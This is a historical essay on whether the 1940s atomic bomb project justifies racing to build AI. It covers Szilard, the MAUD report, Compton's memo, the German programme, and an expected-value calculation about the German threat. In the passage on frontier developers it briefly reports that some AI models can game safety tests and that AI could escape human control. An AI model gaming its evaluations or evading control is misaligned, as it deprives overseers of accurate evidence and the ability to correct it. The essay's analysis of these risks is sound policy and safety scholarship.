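# The Atomic Bomb Project of the 1940s as a Precedent for Racing in AI Development

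## Technology races, the atomic bomb project and AI: the basic facts

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Many of the scientists who pressed for it feared that Nazi Germany would otherwise build one first. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often cite the project as a precedent because companies and governments now argue similarly that they must build powerful AI quickly, or someone they trust less will build it first. We can test that argument against the history by looking at what happened to the urgency after Germany turned out to be nowhere near a bomb and before the Soviet Union replaced it as the rival.

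### Races, sprints and the security dilemma

A race is a contest in which each side hurries because it believes another may finish first. A rival is another party that is able to reach the same goal and is trying to. A lead is how far the front-runner is ahead of the next competitor, in time or capability. A monopoly is sole possession of the technology. Race pressure is the pressure to go faster or accept more risk that comes from having a rival. A sprint is a crash programme that uses very large resources to try to finish as early as possible.

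Suppose a woman is preparing to open a café and hears that a chain plans to open one across the street. She opens two weeks early and skips the second wiring check. Some of her haste comes from already paying rent, and the rest is race pressure. Now suppose the chain has dropped its plan without her knowing. She still hurries because she believes the chain is coming. It is no longer an actual rival, but it is still a believed rival, meaning one that decision-makers think exists. If she learns of the cancellation and still skips the wiring check, the chain cannot fully explain her decision.

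Governments have made the café owner's mistake too. In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union had a lead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States sprinted to close the "missile gap". A 1961 intelligence estimate, later disclosed by the former nuclear adviser Daniel Ellsberg, put the Soviet force at four missiles, against about forty American ones. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives both the missile gap and the Manhattan Project as examples of sprints against a danger that did not exist.

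Many technologies have no finishing line. As the blogger Scott Alexander observed in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, nobody won electricity or the car in a way that changed the balance of power, and every developed country now has both. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. Alexander expected AI to be more like the stealth bomber, where the side that is two years behind has somewhat worse machines, unless AI at some threshold began to improve itself so fast that a small lead became an enormous one. Whether or not finishing first brings a large advantage, people who believe it does will feel pressure to race.

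States also face what the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950). Steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel threatened, and they respond in kind. Herz began with a world split into two blocs and armed with atomic bombs, though he thought the dilemma was as old as human society. Another political scientist, Jervis (1978), contrasted states with private individuals in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming law-abiding people, but the large navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid any coast and cut off any colony.

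Jervis used two games to show how states can fail to restrain themselves even when restraint would leave them all better off. In Rousseau's stag hunt, the hunters catch a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts, but one who chases a rabbit gets a smaller meal and leaves the others with nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, so he deserts only if he doubts that the others will stay. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, so in a single round he has reason to defect even if he trusts the other completely.

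In a stag hunt over a dangerous weapon, a government would stop building once it was sure that nobody else was building, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would carry on, because it most wants to be the only owner. Jervis argued that the strongest drive in both games is the fear of being exploited by holding back while the other side does not. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what others do, but few people in 1939 would have said that a country facing an enemy with atomic bombs was in that position.

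### Fission, uranium and plutonium

Every atom has a nucleus at its centre, a cluster of protons and neutrons. Fission occurs when a neutron strikes a heavy nucleus and splits it into two smaller ones, which releases energy. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in uranium in Berlin in December 1938, and the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it within weeks. A uranium nucleus also releases neutrons when it splits, usually two, according to *The Manhattan Project*, the official American history by Gosling (2010). Those neutrons can split more nuclei, which release more neutrons in turn, creating a chain reaction. A reactor controls this reaction to produce steady heat, but an uncontrolled chain reaction can cause an explosion.

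By April 1939 anyone could read in the journal *Nature* that a chain reaction was possible. The obstacle was getting the material for a bomb. Uranium atoms come in several weights, or isotopes, and more than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs. Uranium-235 can, but it makes up only about one atom in 140. The two are chemically identical, so engineers had to separate them by their slight difference in weight. Gosling reports that extracting one gram of uranium-235 with the laboratory instrument available in 1940 would have taken 27,000 years.

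Plutonium offered a way to avoid separating uranium isotopes. It is a man-made element that forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Because it is a different element, chemists can separate it from the uranium. That was far easier than separating isotopes, but at the start of 1942 nobody had made a reactor work. The chemical separation would also have exposed anyone nearby to extreme radiation, so the Americans eventually did it by remote control, watching on early closed-circuit television.

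A country could understand how the bomb worked and still need years to build the factories to make one. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord attributes about 60 per cent of the American project's budget to isotope separation and 8 per cent to all the theoretical and practical science. An outsider who knew only that a rival had excellent physicists therefore knew rather little about how close it was to having a bomb.

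### The Manhattan Project

The American government took up uranium research in October 1939, after Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt, but spent little on it for three years. The Manhattan Project formally began on 13 August 1942, when the Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District, with its first headquarters in New York. Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who had overseen the Pentagon's construction, took command on 17 September. Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime science office, dealt with the President, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, advised on which methods to pursue. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the bombs.

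On 2 December 1942, a team in Chicago led by the physicist Enrico Fermi achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Roosevelt approved construction of the full-scale plants on 28 December. Most of the money went to three remote sites. The shares below come from Ord.

| Site | Main work | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Separating uranium-235 | 60% |
| Hanford, Washington | Producing plutonium | 20% |
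| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and building the bombs | 4% |

Gosling puts total spending at about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, while Ord counts $1.83 billion up to August 1945, or about nine days of American war spending. At its peak in June 1944, the project employed some 125,000 people, and that year it took about 0.4 per cent of the country's economic output. This scale makes it the usual comparison for a rapid, large-scale effort. The first test took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later. The United States then held a monopoly until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

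### What AI developers are building

A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that builds the most capable AI models of its time. The best-known examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their main products are general-purpose systems that can write, program, analyse and do many other tasks. Several aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and some aim to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of them. The policy researcher Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) wrote in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that some experts expected AGI before 2030 and that private companies were doing most of the work with minimal oversight.

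By the summer of 2026, expected timelines were shorter. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, the historian Garton Ash (2026) found experts in Silicon Valley predicting "recursive self-improvement", in which each AI model trains its successor, within a couple of years. He noted that the entrepreneur Elon Musk foresees an age of abundance but also estimates a 10 to 20 per cent chance that killer robots murder everyone.

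People may use a powerful model to do harm, and a model may act in ways that its developer did not intend and cannot stop. Finding such faults before release takes time. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary from a British security institute, points out that companies must trade speed to market against thorough safety testing. The tests are also less reliable because some models can game them. Many frontier developers have published a safety framework, a policy stating which safeguards each dangerous capability requires before the developer proceeds. These policies are largely voluntary, so a developer under race pressure can loosen its own. Ord, drawing on a mathematical model from 2013, explains that a developer might do so because each team in a winner-takes-all race is tempted to cut corners on safety to finish first.

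Rapid development also makes it harder for governments to respond. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by independent experts and drawing on nominees from more than 30 countries, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those who wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

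### Why people compare the two cases

Both researchers and governments compare AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by the peace researcher Hatz (2025), reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The historian Adam Tooze notes that the White House has tied its Genesis Mission for AI directly to the wartime atomic bomb project, in Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project", 2026).

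Scientists in several countries knew from the start that an atomic bomb would matter enormously, whereas most inventors learn only afterwards what their work has changed. Many AI developers have a similar view of their own work, which is one reason to compare the two. Ord values the atomic bomb case because the scientists had this foresight and their plans and arguments are on record. He also values it because all five major powers of the war attempted a bomb, which lets historians study the same problem under different conditions.

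The atomic bomb and AI also both involve extreme stakes. Many people at frontier AI developers think that superintelligence might destroy civilisation. In *Why would anyone build it?*, the legal scholar Tallarita (2026) studied the history of the bomb to learn why people build something they consider so dangerous. He found that the physicists' reasons closely resembled those that AI developers give today.

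Fear of the other side is one of the main reasons. The refugee physicists who campaigned for an American bomb feared a German one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world, and in the same essay he warned that AI could escape human control. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, sees a contradiction between these claims, because it is not obvious that the leading state would still control an AI powerful enough to settle the contest between states. Bauschard also raises the security dilemma from China's side, asking how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants.

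The comparison has many critics. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The most common objection is that a bomb is a single kind of weapon from a government programme, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology from private companies. Hatz replies that a precedent can be useful without being a close match, because it helps to know that a policy which worked for uranium would fail for software. Ord sees the history as "a detailed account of another traveller’s journey in a nearby land" rather than a map.

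### Three questions, and other reasons to hurry

For each period from 1939 to December 2026, three questions separate race pressure from the talk about it:

- Whom did decision-makers believe to be the rival?
- What was that rival in fact doing?
- What risks did decision-makers accept in order to go faster?

Decision-makers hurry because of what they believe about a rival, but whether hurrying makes their country safer depends on what the rival is actually doing, which they seldom know at the time. One way they fill the gap is mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an opponent knows and does what they would in its place. A rival's progress may be even harder to judge when the technology is software. The AI researcher Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, has warned that a country can easily fake progress in AI and so lead others to chase, at great expense, abilities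 that nobody has.

Race pressure is also only one motive for speed. Wartime leaders wanted to end the war, and Groves made his decisions so that a bomb would be ready in time to use in it. He would have had that deadline even if no other country had ever thought of building a bomb. Companies want to earn money, and a model doesn't bring in sales revenue while it is still being tested. Some people expect AI to bring abundance and would want it sooner even if there were only one developer.

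Curiosity and career ambition also played a part, though they are harder to see in official papers. All five great powers began work on reactors before they knew that a reactor could supply material for a bomb, partly to learn about fission and partly in the hope of a new source of energy. Fermi and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie resisted secrecy because they wanted to publish their own discoveries. In the autumn of 1942 American laboratories competed for funds and credit, each wanting the project to adopt its own separation method. This rivalry did not depend on events in Germany, but Gosling writes that it added to the urgency created by the war.

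These motives usually have the same effect, so a single hurried decision rarely shows which of them was at work. Their effects differ when the news about the rival changes. Ord expects a project to slow down if it learns that its competitors are far behind, but that news would not change a deadline set by a war or by investors.

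## 1939 to 1942: fear of a German bomb starts the American project

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the neutron chain reaction in London in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He feared that Germany would make a weapon of it, and in 1936 he gave his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He was living in New York when he learned of fission in January 1939 and realised that uranium might sustain the reaction.

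Szilard asked physicists outside Germany to stop publishing on the subject. According to Ord, Fermi thought being conservative meant playing down a possibility that might come to nothing, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the chain reaction would work and taking precautions. In March 1939 the two discussed it with Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, who sided with Szilard. Fermi accepted the majority view and kept quiet. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published that spring. On 29 April the *New York Times* carried an article on the possibility of large fission explosions, and on the same day German scientists held a secret meeting on fission.

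Szilard later persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite would work in a reactor, and in May 1940 he persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to hold back a paper on what is now called plutonium. It is unclear how much this hampered Germany. Ord thinks Fermi's silence probably left the Germans dependent on heavy water, a rare form of water that can replace graphite in a reactor, but he notes that Soviet physicists published good measurements of graphite and the Germans apparently missed them. German scientists did read a June 1940 paper in which two American physicists reported discovering element 93, which decays into plutonium.

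### Einstein's letter and the Uranium Committee

Secrecy could only slow Germany down, so Szilard also tried to interest the American government. He and the economist Alexander Sachs, a Roosevelt adviser, worked with Einstein on a letter to the President. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, Einstein (1939) wrote that physicists would almost certainly achieve a chain reaction soon. He thought it conceivable, "though much less certain", that this would lead to extremely powerful bombs, perhaps too heavy for an aircraft to carry.

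Einstein offered two pieces of evidence about Germany. It had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German diplomat, was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American work on uranium. This evidence suggested that somebody in Germany was interested in uranium, but it did not show that anyone was building a bomb. Einstein accordingly asked Roosevelt only to appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, look after the supply of uranium ore and find money for university experiments, partly from private donors.

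The outbreak of war delayed the letter, and Sachs delivered it only on 11 October 1939, according to the US National Archives. Roosevelt replied eight days later that he had set up a board to investigate, which became the Uranium Committee (*President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, 1939). According to Smyth's official 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the committee first met on 21 October and recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. Over the next three years the programme spent about $15 million, less than 1 per cent of what the bomb eventually cost.

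Gosling writes that Roosevelt approved the research because he believed the United States could not risk Hitler alone having such bombs. Roosevelt therefore already feared a German bomb two years before the sprint, but he lacked a good reason to think that anyone could build one in time for the war.

### Frisch and Peierls make the case for deterrence

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, England, calculated what would happen in a lump of nearly pure uranium-235. Frisch saw that fast neutrons would split much of the uranium before the heat pushed it apart. Others had assumed that a bomb, like a reactor, would need slow neutrons, which would have split too little of the uranium in time. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, told the British government that about a pound of uranium-235 could explode with the force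 of 1,000 tons of dynamite.

They then set out why Britain should build such a bomb:

- No shelter would protect large numbers of people against it.
- The best reply to a German bomb was therefore the threat to use a similar one.
- Separating the uranium would take at least several months, so it would be too late to start once Germany was known to have a bomb.
- Britain should start at once, even if it never meant to attack with the weapon.

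Frisch and Peierls doubted that Britain could properly use the bomb, because the wind would spread radioactive material that would kill many civilians. They wanted it as a deterrent, which Britain would need only if Germany was building a bomb.

They admitted that they had no information about German work. Because all the theory was in print, they thought it "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing the weapon, but also quite possible that no German had thought of it. They suggested checking what was happening at the uranium mines under German control, whether Germany had bought uranium abroad, and where Klaus Clusius was. Clusius, a Munich chemist, had invented what they considered the best method of separation.

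Frisch and Peierls also thought a separation plant could be small enough to escape notice, which would make a German project hard to detect. This was a serious mistake. The Hiroshima bomb used 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, and one of the American separation plants was among the largest buildings in the world. If they had known the true scale, they could have told the government that a German uranium bomb would be much harder to build and hide.

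### The MAUD report and Roosevelt's approval

The British government set up the codenamed MAUD Committee to examine the idea. The MAUD Committee (1941) began with "more skepticism than belief". By July 1941 it had concluded that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would make a bomb equal to 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a plant producing three bombs a month would cost about £5 million and could supply enough uranium-235 for one bomb by late 1943. Ord calculates that the American uranium plants cost more than forty times what the British had expected.

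The committee knew that Germany had gone to great trouble to obtain heavy water. It thought heavy water had little immediate use in a weapon, but warned that the Germans might have realised this too, and that its own approach would probably occur to "any capable physicist". There was already evidence against this last assumption, because American physicists had worked on uranium for two years without seeing the importance of fast neutrons. In May 1941, Compton's review committee was still describing a bomb that used slow neutrons.

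The MAUD Committee also wanted the bomb for more than deterrence. It expected the bomb to produce "decisive results in the war" and cited its effect on morale and the bombing flights it would save. Even if the war ended first, the committee argued, the effort would not be wasted unless every country disarmed, because no nation would want to be caught without such a weapon. Within sixteen months of Frisch and Peierls's memorandum, the official British case for a bomb had come to include reasons that would still apply after Germany's defeat.

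Vannevar Bush received a draft of the British MAUD report in July 1941. According to OSTI's *The MAUD Report*, a history published by the US Department of Energy, the draft impressed Washington because it came from people with high standing there and contained actual plans. It also reminded readers that fission had been discovered in Germany and that much of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin had been working on uranium since spring 1940. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the Uranium Committee, had filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered. He told Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, about the British results, and the two men lobbied for a larger project.

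Until September 1941, James Conant wanted to shelve uranium work for the duration of the war. He changed his mind then, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward* (2014) quotes him telling the physicists that, now that they had shown him plans for an effective weapon, "we must do it first". The British calculations had convinced him that a bomb was possible for the Allies and therefore also for the Germans, though he had received no new information from Germany.

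Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. Roosevelt told him to pursue research and development as fast as possible but to come back for permission before starting production. The physicist Cameron Reed notes that the official historians Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson nevertheless treat this meeting as the fundamental decision to proceed. OSTI concludes that the government committed itself to the project in steps rather than through a single decision.

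After the United States entered the war in December, those steps came faster. On 9 March 1942, Bush (1942) sent Roosevelt a progress report that raised the possibility of a race with the enemy. Roosevelt (1942) replied two days later, in *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*, that time was "very much of the essence". By that spring the project had plenty of money and a clear goal, and its leaders mainly lacked time.

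### Compton's memo of June 1942

Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate, ran the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where Fermi was working towards the first reactor. On 22 June 1942 Compton wrote to Bush that the German threat was even more imminent than they had supposed. If the Germans knew what the Americans knew, he warned, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". The Americans did not plan to have their own bombs until 1944.

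Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence on Germany and asked in the memo for more intelligence work. Compton based his date for a German bomb on American scientists' new belief that they could build one in about two years. He reasoned that German scientists were equally able and had probably started earlier, so they would finish earlier. The Americans had good evidence about their own work and some evidence of an early German start, but none that German physicists had reached the same conclusions or that German leaders had agreed to pay for the factories.

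The American scientists judged German progress by their own, so every American advance made the German bomb seem nearer. Wellerstein finds that their fear peaked in mid-1942, just as they became confident enough in their own bomb to move from research to production. Compton had also seen that able physicists could miss the main idea, because his own committee had missed it a year earlier.

The memo also served Compton's interests, since he wanted the American programme to go faster and his laboratory would benefit if it did. Wellerstein calls the fears self-serving but thinks they were genuine, and other leading scientists shared them, including Conant, Lawrence and the chemist Harold Urey. Compton wrote that "we dare not discount their knowledge". Like Szilard in 1939, he thought it safest to plan for the worst case. That can be sensible when underestimating a rival would be disastrous,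 but it gives a government no information about what the rival is doing.

### What Germany was doing

Germany had started early, in April 1939, when a government research council convened the first group of scientists, later called the Uranium Club. The army's weapons office took the work over when war broke out in September. In 1940 Germany captured the world's only large heavy-water plant, in Norway. In the spring of 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading theorist, and his colleague Robert Döpel built an experimental reactor core in Leipzig that multiplied neutrons, slightly before Fermi's group did. This would have alarmed Compton if he had known.

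But the German experiments were small. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) reports that the Leipzig core held about 570 kilograms of uranium. Fermi's reactor that December used more than 40 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide. Germany made less than 14 tonnes of uranium metal in the whole war, too little to fill even one small American reactor of 1943. The wartime budget for the uranium programme was about 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket.

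The German programme's chance of becoming a bomb project disappeared in stages, though accounts of the decision often give a single date in June 1942.

| Date | Allies | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 1939 | Roosevelt sets up the Uranium Committee | Army takes over the Uranium Club |
| Spring 1940 | Frisch and Peierls write their memorandum | Army chooses heavy water for its reactors |
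| October–December 1941 | Roosevelt approves faster research | With the Russian campaign going badly, an order stops research that will not produce results in time for the war |
| February–March 1942 | Roosevelt tells Bush that time is essential | Army reviews the uranium work and is handing it back to the civilian research council |
| June 1942 | Compton warns of German bombs in 1943 | Albert Speer, the armaments minister, concludes that a bomb is not worth pursuing and starts the V-2 programme |

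Reactor research continued after June 1942, and Heisenberg later recalled that it first received large funds in the spring of 1942. Historians disagree about what the scientists were trying to do. Mark Walker, whose work Popp and colleagues dispute, has argued that the scientists worked as hard as they could with the materials they had, and that Germany saw little need for a wonder weapon while it was winning. Once the war turned against Germany in early 1942, the army had to concentrate on projects that would produce results quickly.

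Popp and colleagues reply that Germany never had a bomb project to cancel. The army's review report of February 1942 praised plutonium as an explosive in its introduction and conclusion, but the technical chapters showed that nobody had worked on it and did not mention the fission of uranium-235 by fast neutrons, on which a uranium bomb depends. No German physicist had written anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, so ministers had no sound estimate to base a large investment on. Wellerstein thinks the Germans knew more, and that they saw the same possibilities as the Americans but judged the task harder and riskier. Compton's reasoning failed on either account, because the Germans either knew less than he assumed or drew a different conclusion from the same facts.

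Some of the German scientists later gave moral reasons for not having built a bomb. After the war, the British interned ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house with hidden microphones. When news of Hiroshima arrived, von Weizsäcker suggested that they had not built a bomb because, on principle, they had not wanted to. Walker recounts in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024) that Otto Hahn did not believe this and that another internee, Erich Bagge, called it absurd. Heisenberg gave a more practical reason, saying that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 workers.

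### Did fear of igniting the atmosphere stop the Germans?

*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022), an essay on the lessons of the atomic bomb for AI, gives three reasons why Germany chose not to race for one. Speer and the physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. The raw materials and labour were needed for other weapons. And Heisenberg could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere.

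The evidence for the third reason is a passage that Ord quotes from Speer's memoirs. Speer remembered asking Heisenberg whether people could control a fission reaction with certainty or whether it might continue as a chain reaction. Heisenberg gave no final answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought of turning the earth into a glowing star.

This is weak support for the claim. Speer published the book in 1969, more than 25 years after the conversations. By his own account, what he told Hitler confirmed the view that there was "not much profit in the matter". Hitler sometimes joked about scientists setting the globe on fire, but he didn't expect it to happen in his lifetime. He seems to have already lost interest rather than been put off by the danger. The question was also about fission spreading without limit, whereas the American scientists who examined atmospheric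 ignition in 1942 were worried about nuclear fusion in the air.

Other evidence better supports the practical reasons. The order to drop slow research came in December 1941, six months before Speer reached his conclusion. Popp and colleagues explain the absence of a German bomb through timing, money, organisation and missing theory, without mentioning ignition. Heisenberg may have left Speer's question open, but there is no good reason to think a clear answer would have produced a German Manhattan Project.

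### Was starting the sprint a mistake?

Belfield argues that the race was an illusion and that its main effect was to bring nuclear weapons into the world sooner, perhaps by a decade. Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all judged that a bomb would cost too much and probably come too late. He thinks the United States would have reached the same conclusion without the scientists' campaign, and would have struggled to justify the expense after the war. A bomb built in the mid-1950s would have come after Stalin's death, when Belfield thinks international control might have had a better chance.

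Walker agrees about the cause, finding it hard to imagine the United States spending so much on such a futuristic weapon without the German uranium work and credible reports of it. He concludes that there would otherwise have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945. How long the bomb would have been delayed is much less certain. Once the MAUD Committee had shown that a bomb was feasible, governments had a reason to build one whether or not Germany did. A postwar programme might have been slower and cheaper without a ten-year delay. Belfield also dates the advocacy of a Manhattan Project to Einstein's letter, although Einstein asked only for a contact person and some research money.

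Ord considers the decision to race Germany reasonable, because a German monopoly would have been terrifying and nobody in the Allied programmes could rule it out. Even with hindsight, he calls the German bomb a serious threat, because Germany made an early political commitment and had the industry to succeed. As evidence, he says Germany spent more on the V-2 than the Americans did on the Manhattan Project. The figures from Popp and colleagues do not support this. The 2 billion marks spent on the V-2 were worth about $800 million at the 1940 exchange rate, less than half the American total, though the spending was about as large a burden on Germany's smaller economy.

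Popp and colleagues judge that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, but might just have managed a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had launched an aggressive project by about mid-1940. That makes the early fear more reasonable than the later one. When Frisch and Peierls wrote, Germany still had time to start such a project. By June 1942, when Compton warned of a German bomb, it was probably too late for Germany to finish one in time, whatever Speer decided.

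Several commenters on Belfield's essay raised the problem of hindsight. One asked what would have happened if the scientists' worst fears had been correct, and argued that a government facing such uncertainty should weigh the possible outcomes, not simply be sceptical. Another objected that Belfield drew his lessons from two cases of overestimating a rival and barely discussed cases of underestimating one. Belfield replied that he had meant to offer a cautionary tale, not to show which error is more common.

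Belfield conceded that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", meaning on the information available beforehand, to join a project meant to deter Hitler. Einstein's regret is consistent with this. He said in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would fail, but he could not have known that in 1939. Belfield and his critics therefore agree on more than the word "illusory" suggests. They still disagree about how much harm an early bomb did and how hard the Allies should have tried to find out whether they had a rival.

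### An illustrative calculation

A simple expected-value calculation shows how a small risk could justify starting. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not historical estimates. Let *p* be the chance that Germany gets a bomb during the war, *L* the harm if Germany alone has one, *r* the share of that harm which an American bomb would prevent, and *C* the cost of the American sprint. *C* includes the danger of bringing nuclear weapons into the world sooner. Considering only the German threat, starting is worthwhile if

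*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Suppose that *L* is 100, *r* is one half and *C* is 2. The sprint is then worthwhile whenever *p* is above 4 per cent. If decision-makers put the chance of a German bomb at 10 per cent, the expected benefit is 0.10 × 0.5 × 100 = 5, well above *C*, even though they think Germany will probably fail.

The answer depends heavily on *C*. Someone who shares Belfield's view of the damage done by an early bomb might set *C* at 10. That raises the threshold to 20 per cent, so a 10 per cent risk would be too small to justify the sprint.

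New evidence changes *p*. Imagine that analysts read the German physics journals and find no sign of a bomb project. They would see this 90 per cent of the time if there were no German bomb on the way, but also 50 per cent of the time if there were one, because a careful government would hide it. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the chance of a German bomb falls from 10 to 5.8 per cent:

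(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.058

Next, agents look for factories, large purchases of uranium and physicists who have vanished from their universities. These are harder to hide, so suppose that agents would miss a real project only 10 per cent of the time and would again find nothing in 90 per cent of cases where there is none. If the two searches are independent, finding nothing brings the chance of a real project below 1 per cent.

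| Evidence so far | Chance of a German bomb | Expected benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5.0 | 2 |
| Nothing in the journals | 5.8% | 2.9 | 2 |
| No factories either | 0.7% | 0.3 | 2 |

On these numbers, the journals alone would not justify stopping, but the second search would. Money already spent should not count as a reason to continue. If a quarter of the original cost was money and all of that money has been spent, the remaining cost is still 1.5, far above the expected benefit of 0.3.

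The Allies had begun to study German scientific papers. Peierls surveyed the German literature for the first few years of the war and concluded that Germany had "no crash program". In August 1942, two months after Compton's memo, he and the physicist Klaus Fuchs reviewed about six months of German papers and again found little to alarm them. German journals published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by scientists a bomb project would have needed. Popp and colleagues think the Americans probably never studied them systematically. Fuchs recognised that the papers could have been a deception, so agents still had to look for the factories. Ord is surprised that the Allies appear to have spied so little on the German programme when fear of it had inspired their own.

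The calculation counts only one use for a bomb, countering Germany. The MAUD Committee had already given two other reasons to build one: to win the war and to avoid being without the weapon afterwards. For anyone who accepted those reasons, the expected benefit would have stayed well above zero even if *p* had fallen to zero.

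## 1942 to 1944: the risks accepted to save time

In the spring of 1942 the leaders of the American project did not know which method would produce enough material for a bomb. The cautious approach was to test the methods on a small scale, pick the best one and then build a factory, but that would have taken years. The leaders were short of time but not of money, so they paid for several methods at once and began building factories before the scientists had finished the research.

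### Four methods at once

Three of the four candidate methods separated uranium-235 from uranium-238. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so that the heavier atoms drift outwards. Gaseous diffusion pumps the gas through a barrier with millions of tiny holes, which the lighter atoms pass through slightly more often. The electromagnetic method fires charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more sharply. The fourth was to make plutonium in a reactor.

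In May 1942 Bush told Conant to meet the heads of the research groups and recommend what to do, regardless of cost. Gosling writes that the group could not pick a clear front-runner and was unwilling to abandon any method, so on 23 May it recommended developing all four as fast as possible.

A hypothetical example shows how backing several methods at once improves the odds. If each method has a 40 per cent chance of delivering in time, a project that relies on one will probably fail. If it backs four and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87 per cent (1 − 0.6⁴). But backing four methods does not protect against a problem they share. All of them would have been useless if the bomb itself could not work, and the official Los Alamos history, *Technical Review to August 1944*, records that in April 1943 there was still no absolute experimental proof that it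 could.

In October 1942 Groves found the Chicago laboratory weighing several designs for a plutonium-producing reactor and gave it a week to choose. He told the scientists that even a wrong decision was better than none. Because time mattered more than money, he said, they should pursue more than one design if none stood out.

On 12 November the committee that oversaw the project for the armed forces and Bush's office dropped the centrifuge. It sent the other three methods straight to full-scale construction, without the small pilot plants that engineers normally use to find faults. Groves wanted the chemical company DuPont to build the plutonium works. DuPont had warned him that it could mass-produce plutonium by 1945 at the earliest, and that even this was unlikely. He told the company to start design and construction anyway on 1 December, the day before a reactor first worked.

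| Method | State in November 1942 | What happened next | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Test models kept breaking | Cancelled; small teams made it work after the war | Not listed separately |
| Gaseous diffusion | No uranium-235 produced, no usable barrier | Plant begun without a barrier | 26% |
| Electromagnetic | Small enriched samples | Plant ran months late | 24% |
| Plutonium | No working reactor | Production plant at Hanford | 20% |
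| Thermal diffusion | Left to the Navy | Added in 1944 as a first stage | 1% |

The cost shares are from Ord, who thinks giving up on the centrifuge was one of the project's few mistakes. The centrifuge later became about fifty times more efficient than the other ways of separating uranium.

### What haste did to the factories

Contractors broke ground for the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge on 18 February 1943, a month before the engineers settled its design. Copper was short, so the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets. When operators started the first unit that autumn, vacuum tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out the magnet coils. Groves shut it down in December and had the coils sent back to the manufacturer. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

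Gosling blames these breakdowns on the decision to skip a pilot plant. The breakdowns therefore used up some of the time that decision had saved, though a pilot plant would also have taken months to build and run.

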